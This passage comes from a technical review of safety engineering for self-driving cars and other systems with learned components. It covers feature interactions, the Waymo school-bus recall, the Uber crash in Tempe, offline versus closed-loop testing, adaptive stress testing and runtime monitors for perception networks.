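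- The first model's test may reward something the second model doesn't need. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which is bad for a second model that has to tell breeds apart.
- The second model may be too simple to use the better output. In one of their constructed examples, more accurate positions leave two groups of points that no straight line can separate, and the second model can only draw straight lines.
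- The second model may have too few training examples to learn the more complicated pattern that the better output requires.

When two models feed a third, improving one of them can make the whole system worse. Suppose a car has two detectors and brakes if either finds a person. Out of 100 people, the first detector misses ten and the second misses ten others, so the car finds everyone. Engineers then improve the first detector until it misses only five people, but the second detector also misses all five. The car now misses five people instead of none, even though the first detector's error rate has halved.

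Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. Such systems can use one model to estimate depth and another to detect the cars and pedestrians. The depth model's average score could improve because it measures buildings and road surfaces more accurately, even if it becomes slightly less accurate around pedestrians, who fill little of the image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving one model often improves the later ones too. An engineer therefore has good reason to try a better model, but has to retest the rest of the system before releasing it.

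### Conflicting functions

Two functions can each behave as designed and still produce unwanted behaviour when both are active. Software engineers call this a feature interaction. The standard example comes from telephone networks in the 1990s, where call forwarding and call waiting gave conflicting instructions for a call to a busy line. Kästner and colleagues give a more recent example of a blog with two plugins, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each plugin would pass a test on its own, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the text that the weather plugin is looking for.

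Many functions in a car affect the same brakes and steering. Engineers can look for conflicts by checking whether each pair of functions could be active in the same situation, use the same resource or pursue opposing goals. Kästner and colleagues say that this manual inspection is common and often works without formal specifications. It becomes laborious as the system grows. They cite a count of 18 learned models in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and those models alone form 153 pairs.

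Designers can also prepare for conflicts they have not foreseen. If cruise control, emergency braking and the map each produce a different target speed, a simple rule is to use the lowest. This rule settles any disagreement about speed, whatever caused it, but the lowest speed is not always the safest. If the emergency braking function falsely detects a pedestrian, the rule makes the car brake unnecessarily.

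### Feedback through the surroundings

Two systems can affect each other without exchanging any data. In a house with automatic heating, a ceiling fan and windows that open by themselves, the fan may blow warm air from the heater out of an open window. To predict this, an engineer would need to know the rules in each device, the layout of the house and how air moves through it.

Vehicles on the road are connected through their behaviour. Developers usually test a self-driving car in simulation against vehicles that follow a script or a simple rule. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the car under test avoids such a vehicle. When the second vehicle also ran self-driving software, with the same starting point and destination, the two collided. Each car had planned its path around what it expected the other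 to do, and each then changed its path in response to the other, whereas a scripted vehicle would have kept to its course.

Cavaleri and colleagues built a tool called EVITA to search for more of these situations. It generates traffic scenes, then selects and varies them over many rounds, favouring those with many different interactions and few cars. It counts an interaction when a car's planned path differs substantially from the one it planned just before and the likely reason is another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. In tests on Apollo and on an open-source motion planner, EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than an earlier tool for testing several self-driving cars together. The tests were run in simulation, so they show that such collisions are possible but not how often they would happen in traffic.

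Feedback can also build up over months. Sculley and colleagues describe two investment companies whose models predict share prices. If one company improves its model or introduces a bug, its trades change the market data that the other company's model uses, even if neither company knows that the other's model exists.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the defect in a December filing to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

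The defect involved two functions. One made the car stop for a school bus and wait. The other made it avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, which required the software to predict what those vehicles intended to do. Waymo states that the second function had been present earlier without causing this behaviour. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method of prediction. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

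Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through routine monitoring, but only later identified it as the first known case of the defect. The first related traffic citation came three days later. The same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025).

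In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, identified the cause, and developed a correction. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board met on 2 December, considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

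Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. According to Michigan Public, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes there alone in a letter. The two figures measure different things, since police don't cite every illegal pass and a pass can have a cause other than the defect. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car passed a bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

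Waymo says the remedy changed the car's priorities, so that it no longer puts getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The old priorities were the weakness, and they were apparently in the software before August. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, they were a dormant fault that the new predictions activated.

Waymo does not disclose whether the new predictions were less accurate than the old ones, or whether the prediction method is a learned component. The new method may have been more accurate on average, in which case a test of prediction accuracy would have supported releasing it. The filing is the company's own account and does not describe the tests that the August release had passed.

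In a later recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both.

### The Tempe crash

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 also involved several parts, but here one was clearly making mistakes. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

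The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
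| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, which showed someone moving steadily across the road. The changing labels would have mattered less if it had kept that history. Instead, it predicted her path from the typical behaviour of the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. The rule for "other" objects is an example of a mismatched assumption, because the software treated an unknown velocity as zero.

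Even if Uber's system had correctly labeled the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then waited for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

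The system also limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and could not have done so before the impact even without the delay. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to slow the car gently and sound an alarm, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

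The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both requested braking. The engineers had noticed this feature interaction and resolved it by disabling one of the functions, so the car lost a safeguard.

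Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could run together.

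The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The board also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes.

In the Waymo case, a change to one part exposed a conflict already in the design, and the failure did not require the cars to misidentify the bus. In Tempe, the classifier was wrong for more than five seconds, and several design choices turned its errors into a collision. Most of those choices had a sensible purpose on their own, such as preventing needless hard braking or stopping two radars from interfering with each other. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

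### Which analysis could have caught each case?

The following assessment relies on hindsight and is not in either official record. A review of functions in pairs is probably the most promising method for identifying the Waymo defect. Stopping for a school bus and not blocking one apply to the same vehicle and can require opposite actions, so an engineer who compared them would have had to ask which takes priority. STPA should also have led engineers to this question. "The car moves off while the bus's stop arm is out" is an obvious unsafe control action, and the next step is to ask what the planner's process model would have to contain for it to give that command. FMEA seems less suitable because Waymo has not said that any part failed to deliver its function.

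Someone analysing the design on paper might still have dismissed the conflict as unlikely, so a test would have been a useful second defence. Kästner and colleagues suggest that each plugin in a blog should come with a test that must pass whatever other plugins are installed. The equivalent for a car would be a set of school-bus encounters in which it must stay stopped until the arm retracts, whatever other functions are active. Running these tests on every new release would have revealed the defect, provided the set included the situation in which the car calculated that it was in the way.

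FMEA or HAZOP could have found the tracking problem in the Tempe crash. A team that listed "the classification keeps changing" as a failure mode and followed its effect into the path prediction would have discovered that the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history with each change. A simulation in which engineers switched a pedestrian's label several times a second would have revealed the same problem without anyone tracing the code.

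STPA is better suited to the delayed braking, in which two controllers relied on each other. The software waited for the operator, who had stopped watching because the software was driving. A fault tree would have made the risk of disabling the Volvo system visible, because the engineers would have had to show that the operator and their own software were reliable enough without it.

The Tempe hazards were probably easier to find because Uber already knew about several of them. Its operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this. The Waymo conflict would have been harder to find because a car with 50 functions has 1,225 pairs to review, and nothing in the cars' behavior had suggested that this pair was dangerous until the August release.

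## Do tests of the component predict how the whole system behaves?

A conflict like the one in Waymo's cars appears only when the whole system drives, and testing the whole system is slow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed three days of simulation to test one object detector inside a complete driving system, but only about four minutes to score it on logged data. Developers therefore do most of their testing on logged data and need to know how far they can trust the results.

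### Recordings and closed loops

In an offline or open-loop test, engineers feed a model recorded data and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The outputs don't affect what the model receives next. In an online or closed-loop test, the model's outputs control a car, which changes the model's next inputs. Most online tests take place in a simulator because failures on a real road are dangerous.

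Suppose a network steers one degree too far left for every image. In an offline test, the images come from a drive in which a human stayed in the middle of the lane, so the error remains one degree. Online, the network steers the car, so the car drifts left. The next image then shows the road from an unusual position, perhaps one missing from the training data, and the error may grow.

The pedestrian detector affects the car only when the planner brakes. Once it does, a recording no longer shows what the camera would have seen, because the driver in the recording may have braked later or not at all.

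Offline tests can also be too strict. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed it on the right. Other road users in a recording also don't react to the car being tested.

A component can perform much worse in the whole system than in its own tests. In *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), a driving model made 100 percent of the intended progress in open-loop tests at two intersections. When it replanned repeatedly in a closed loop, progress fell to 76 percent going straight and 45 percent turning right, as small drifts accumulated.

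### Early experiments with steering networks

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Offline, they measured the squared difference between each network's steering angle and an expert program's. Online, each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data, while the expert program controlled the accelerator and brake.

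The correlation between steering error and the share of completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn, while the other completed most of its trips. A brief, large error during a turn can cause a crash while hardly changing the average error.

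Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlation only for the half of the networks that scored better on the offline test. Leaving out the worst half usually weakens a correlation, so 0.39 probably understates the correlation across all 45 networks. The figure for the better half is still more useful, since nobody would put the worst networks in a car.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included small disturbances from which the expert had to recover, and it reached 0.77 with two additional cameras facing sideways. The extra images showed the road from positions and angles that a car reaches after a mistake.

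Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online results scenario by scenario. They took three steering networks from a public competition and ran each in 90 simulated scenarios. A network failed offline if its average steering error was at least 2.5 degrees, and online if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane.

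| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5 percent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 percent for Chauffeur and 60.0 percent for Komanda. In nearly all of these disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. Across the three networks, offline tests caught 74 of the 224 online failures. Failing offline was strong evidence of a problem, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline also failed online. Passing offline was very little evidence that a run would pass online, because 77 percent of the runs that passed offline failed online, compared with 83 percent of all runs. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the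 centre of its lane.

The high failure rate suggests that these networks were far from ready for the road. They had learned from a single video of real driving, and the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The percentages also depend on the two thresholds. Schreier and colleagues mention that a later replication with an improved method found a closer relation between the tests. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but small errors can add up in a closed loop wherever the thresholds are set.

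Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of online tests by finding the conditions in which an offline test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, and looked for rules based on the road, the weather and the surroundings. The best rule for predicting when offline and online results would agree was right only 71 percent of the time, and the rules differed for each network.

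This is a problem for organisations that test in separate stages. The US Air Force traditionally tests components and their integration first, and moves to realistic missions only after a system has passed, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The committee concludes that this clear division between stages does not work for AI, because deployed models need continuous testing and retraining.

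### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

An error in a steering network moves the car directly, while a detector's error first passes through the tracker and planner, which may keep it from affecting the car's motion. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 lidar-based detectors, keeping the rest of the driving software the same. The standard detection score, average precision, had a correlation of 0.81 with the simulator's driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score, which was designed for driving, had slightly stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.91.

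These correlations are much higher than those for steering networks, but the experiment's design made high correlations more likely. Half of the detectors were only half trained, which widened the range of detector quality. The researchers also calculated the detection scores from the same simulated drives they used to judge the driving, whereas a developer with a fixed set of recordings has to predict drives that haven't happened yet.

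Average precision, like a plain miss rate, gives distant and nearby misses equal weight. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measured how much the detector's errors change the plan. They trained a neural network to predict where the car would drive, given the objects around it. For each scene, they ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their score, PKL, compares the two predictions:

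PKL = Σ D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here P(x) is the probability that the car will be at position x if the planner receives the true objects, and Q(x) is the same probability if it receives the detected objects instead. The first sum covers several moments in the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose the planner assigns a 90 percent probability to stopping for a pedestrian ahead and 10 percent to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, D is about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probabilities shift only to 89 and 11 percent, D is about 0.0005. Average precision could count both misses equally.

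Philion and colleagues generated scenes in which PKL and standard scores disagreed about which detection errors were worse, and people agreed with PKL 79 percent of the time. This shows that PKL matches human intuition, but not that it predicts crashes. Schreier and colleagues tested a similar measure, though not PKL itself. It measures how far the planned path moves when the planner receives detected instead of true objects. Its correlation was 0.78 with driving score and 0.77 with collisions, both lower than the correlations for average precision. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with driving score.

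A weak planner can also make planner-based scores misleading. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) states that results are comparable only when they come from the same planner, which engineers have to validate first. If a planner, like Uber's in Tempe, makes little allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, it might plan the same path whether or not the detector found such a person. Missing that person would then barely lower the detector's score, even though the detector and the planner are both weak in that situation.

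### Later studies of current driving software

The early steering experiments used simple networks. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a more modern network on harder routes in CARLA. They compared offline errors with a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. Two offline measures that had done relatively well in the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

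Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the model several times with different parts randomly switched off and measuring how much its output varied. The resulting score reached 0.69, but they had optimised its weights, so tuning may explain part of its advantage. An unweighted error measure predicted the driving score better than the weighted one when a small remote-controlled car was driven along a real walkway.

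Measuring the consequences of a planned path appears to predict closed-loop driving better than measuring the path's distance from a human driver's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is an offline test that checks a four-second plan for collisions, road departures and lack of progress. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. The correlation between distance from the human path and the Bench2Drive score was −0.36 across seven systems, which has the expected sign but is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample.

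The result of 0.90 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that NAVSIM predicts safety. Its collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, partly because all eight systems scored near the maximum on it. One system, SafeDrive, had the best offline results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because they say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately.

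*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, is more favourable to offline tests. As the company's researchers made one type of model larger and trained it on more data, both its offline error and its failures in closed-loop simulation fell. They argue that earlier studies found little connection between the two because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once. They also caution that their range of model sizes was too narrow to establish the exact relation between training and failures.

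The variants Aich and colleagues tested also belonged to one family, but they differed in sensors, network design and training length, and some had parts switched off. Improvement on offline tests is probably most trustworthy when developers only scale up a model, and less so when they redesign it. The 2026 survey recommends testing every system both on real recordings and in a closed loop where other road users react to it.

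### Adaptive stress testing

A closed-loop test can still miss a rare failure. If a simulator chooses pedestrians, weather and sensor errors at random, nearly every drive will be uneventful. Adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous drives instead. Ritchie Lee and colleagues describe it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

For the emergency braking system, the engineers first treat the simulation as a series of decisions, one every tenth of a second. The simulator's state at each step includes the position and speed of the car and the pedestrian, and the tracks in the tracker's memory. A search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a missed image, a gust of rain or a pedestrian who suddenly stops. The braking software responds as it would in the car, because the algorithm controls only the surroundings and the errors in the inputs.

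The engineers also need a probability for every disturbance. At each step, the algorithm receives the logarithm of the current disturbance's probability as a reward. If the simulation ends without a collision, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which the engineers can reduce when the car came close to hitting someone. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

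The algorithm repeats the simulation many times and learns which choices lead to higher rewards. It then returns a sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. Engineers can replay this sequence to see where the system went wrong, without access to the internals of the detector or the planner.

Suppose the search finds two collisions, with probabilities invented for illustration. In one, the detector misses a woman in ten images in a row. In the other, it misses her in five images and she stops in front of the car. If each miss has a probability of 5 percent and is independent of the others, and stopping has a probability of 1 percent, then, leaving aside the ordinary steps, the results are

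- ten misses: 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³, with a total reward of about −30;
- five misses and a stop: 0.05⁵ × 0.01 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹, with a total reward of about −20.

The algorithm would report the second collision as the most likely. But misses tend to persist from one image to the next. If each miss after the first has a probability of 90 percent, the first collision has a probability of about 2 percent and the second about 0.03 percent, which makes the first more likely. The algorithm can therefore be relied on to identify the most likely failure only if the engineers give it realistic probabilities.

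### Use on the ACAS X collision avoidance system

ACAS X tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS, which was expected to give too many unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew. A computer calculated ACAS X's advice in advance from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft. Engineers didn't write out the advice as rules, and the system isn't a neural network.

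As part of the team that validated ACAS X, Lee and colleagues tested several prototypes during development. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally of each other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how they handled a complicated simulator that modelled sensors, aircraft and pilots. The algorithm chose the seeds, or starting values, of the simulator's random number generators instead of setting each disturbance directly. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers could replay any failure exactly.

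Lee and colleagues tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS to look for situations where the new system did worse than the old one. No collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, so a failure of ACAS X doesn't by itself show that replacing TCAS was a mistake. They reported their findings to the developers while the design could still change.

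*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later compared adaptive stress testing with simpler searches on software that predicts an aircraft's path. Adaptive stress testing found more failures than random simulation, and those failures were more severe and more likely. It also did better than the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts random sampling towards the worst cases found so far. The comparison covers one piece of software, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

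### Searching for feature interactions

Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely failure, whatever its cause. Other search methods look for failures caused by interactions between features. In 2018, Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues presented one such method, FITEST, and tried it on two versions of an industrial self-driving system.

In such a system, separate software decides which request to follow when functions such as cruise control and pedestrian protection conflict. Like EVITA, the tool that made two self-driving cars collide, FITEST selects and varies simulated traffic scenes over many rounds. It favours scenes that come close to breaking a safety requirement, exercise an untested rule for choosing between functions, or lead the deciding software to override a safer request with a more dangerous one.

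Ben Abdessalem and colleagues found more than twice as many interaction failures this way as with either a search aimed only at covering the code or one aimed only at causing failures. The system's engineers confirmed that the failures came from real faults that their analysis of the functions and requirements had missed. Their confirmation is stronger evidence than the number of failures, because several simulated crashes can share one fault.

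FITEST and EVITA don't require an engineer to guess which functions or cars will conflict, but both depend on the scenes the simulator can produce.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search can find a fault in the simulator instead of the car. If a simulated pedestrian can go from standing still to a sprint in a tenth of a second, an algorithm rewarded for collisions will soon exploit this flaw, which random tests would trigger only occasionally. Also rewarding the algorithm for likely scenarios helps only if the engineers have given such a movement a low probability. They therefore have to check whether each reported failure is physically possible, and preferably reproduce it in a second simulator or with a dummy on a test track.

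Simulated images are another source of false failures. Before their main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of real video, all in sunny weather, and compared the networks' steering errors on the two. The errors differed by an average of 0.6 to 0.7 degrees for Autumn and Komanda, and by 2 degrees for Chauffeur. Chauffeur's difference exceeded 2.5 degrees in a third of the pairs, and in all of those it did worse on the simulated images. The researchers suggest that Chauffeur may have adapted too closely to the texture of real images.

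They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute because the average difference was below 2.5 degrees for all three networks. But 2.5 degrees is also their threshold for failing the offline test, so a difference they regard as acceptable could turn a pass into a failure.

A simulator can also miss real failures. Aich and colleagues point out that CARLA doesn't simulate potholes or brick roads, which shake a car and its camera. A search in CARLA therefore can't find failures that occur only on such surfaces, however long it runs.

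### Examples without a rate

If a search runs 10,000 simulations and finds 50 collisions, the failure rate is not 0.5 percent, because the search chose dangerous situations on purpose. The probability of a single path to a collision doesn't give the rate either, since many other paths may also end in one.

Engineers who need a failure rate can use importance sampling. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, distinguishes it from stress testing. Both methods simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, but importance sampling does so by a known factor. If a certain encounter appears 100 times too often, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The resulting estimate is for the simulated world, so its accuracy for real traffic depends on how well the model of encounters matches that traffic.

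The review stresses that neither method guarantees performance, because neither necessarily covers every scenario. If a search finds no failures in its 10,000 runs, the system may be safe, or the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places. The engineers can't apply the 3/n bound to those runs, because the algorithm didn't draw them from the operational profile.

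## How is off-nominal behaviour recognised while the system is running?

Some conditions that make a system fail will first appear on the road, however long engineers search for them in simulation. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which are separate checks on a system's inputs, outputs or internal state during operation. A monitor can raise an alarm or pass control to a simpler system. SMIRK's checks for unfamiliar images and impossible detections are runtime monitors.

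Monitors are older than machine learning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that traditional monitors compare a system's state with safety rules written by experts. This works well when engineers can measure the state and describe the hazard. Both are hard for a pedestrian detector. The car needs the detector because no other instrument can reliably tell whether someone is in the road, and nobody can write a meaningful safety rule about the activity of single neurons. Monitors for learned components therefore rely on indirect signs of trouble.

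### Checks on the operating conditions

The simplest monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). It could read the car's speed from the wheels, the type of road from a map and the time from a clock, then switch the braking function off at dusk. None of these measurements depends on the detector, so they remain correct when the detector fails.

This monitor misses every failure inside the operational design domain (ODD), such as a failure to recognise a person in a carnival costume on a clear day. Dario and colleagues add that the limits of the ODD don't always match the limits that matter for the network's performance, since "daytime" includes a dark underpass at noon. Engineers can set limits on the image itself, such as a minimum brightness, but a bright image can still contain something that the network has never learned to recognise.

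### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The difference may be in the conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, or in the content, such as a new kind of vehicle. A simple unfamiliarity score for an image x is

u(x) = Σ ((zⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the value of feature j in the image, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training images.

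In an invented example, a monitor scores images by their brightness and contrast. The training images have a mean brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and a mean contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An image taken at dusk with a brightness of 60 and a contrast of 30 is 3 standard deviations from the mean in brightness and 2 in contrast, so it scores 3² + 2² = 13. If both features follow independent bell curves, only 1 percent of ordinary images score above 9.2, and the monitor would flag the dusk image if its threshold were 9.2. A photograph of a wheelchair user in bright sunshine might score close to zero, even if the training data contained no wheelchairs.

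Features from inside the network are more useful. One established method, the Mahalanobis distance, applies a similar formula to these features and also accounts for correlations between them. Dietterich says that recent advances have greatly improved such methods, but that none is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

Engineers can choose the threshold by measuring false alarms on ordinary images, but the detection rate is harder to establish. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can justify an absolute figure for it, because no dataset represents everything the developers did not foresee. A detector that flags 95 percent of the strange images in one dataset may flag far fewer of those on a real road.

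The effectiveness of a check for a known condition is easier to quantify. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a car component is intended only for use in Germany, and half of its out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left the country. If a location check catches 99 percent of those, it catches at least 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope uses.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

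A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network was right on 93.7 percent of ordinary test images, 80.4 percent of images brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9 percent of those brightened by a factor of four.

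A monitor that perfectly separated the ordinary images from those brightened by a factor of two would therefore reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also accept every ordinary image, including the 6.3 percent that the network gets wrong. In a braking system, the needless rejections would make the function unavailable, and the accepted errors could hurt someone.

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong outputs. They tested six monitors on two kinds of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They concluded that good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on that task does not identify the one that catches the most errors. Fitting the monitors only to training images that the network classified correctly also improved their results.

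A monitor can have an acceptable false alarm rate and still miss most unfamiliar inputs, because they can produce signals similar to those from ordinary ones. *TERMon* (2026) used small photographs of animals and vehicles as the ordinary inputs and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary images, a detector using eight features flagged only 4.9 percent of the house numbers. Difficult ordinary photographs had produced much the same signals. The detector flagged 76.2 percent of images with severe changes in contrast, but far fewer with most other kinds of corruption. Eight features are very few, so this result doesn't show what the best available methods can do.

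### Model uncertainty

A monitor can also use the detector's confidence, or run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Both methods work best when the network is uncertain, and they miss confident errors. Networks trained on similar data may all make the same error. When a pedestrian detector misses a person, it produces no box for that person, so there is no confidence score to check.

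*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying the features inside the network on which a landing system's estimates depend, and discarding an estimate when those features are absent. It cites guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for monitoring of the model's "situation representation" as well as its input and output. The method could catch cases where an image looks normal and the network gives a confident output without having picked up the relevant parts of the scene. Developers have to identify the right features first, and probably again after retraining.

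### Agreement between sensors and over time

If a car has both a camera and a radar, a monitor can compare their outputs. When the radar reports an object 40 metres ahead and the camera's detector reports nothing, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The monitor raises no alarm when heavy rain makes both sensors miss the same person.

A monitor can detect some errors without a second sensor by comparing successive images, since people don't vanish from the middle of a road or turn into vehicles. Dario and colleagues cite a monitor that checks an object detector's output for changing labels, disappearing objects and implausible sizes. In the Tempe crash, the software changed the pedestrian's classification repeatedly over several seconds, so a monitor of this kind would probably have raised an alarm well before the impact. It would not help if the detector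 missed a person in every image, because the person's absence would be consistent from one image to the next.

### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can write such checks precisely in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. For the emergency braking system, one rule might be

G(lost → F[0, 0.3 s] found).

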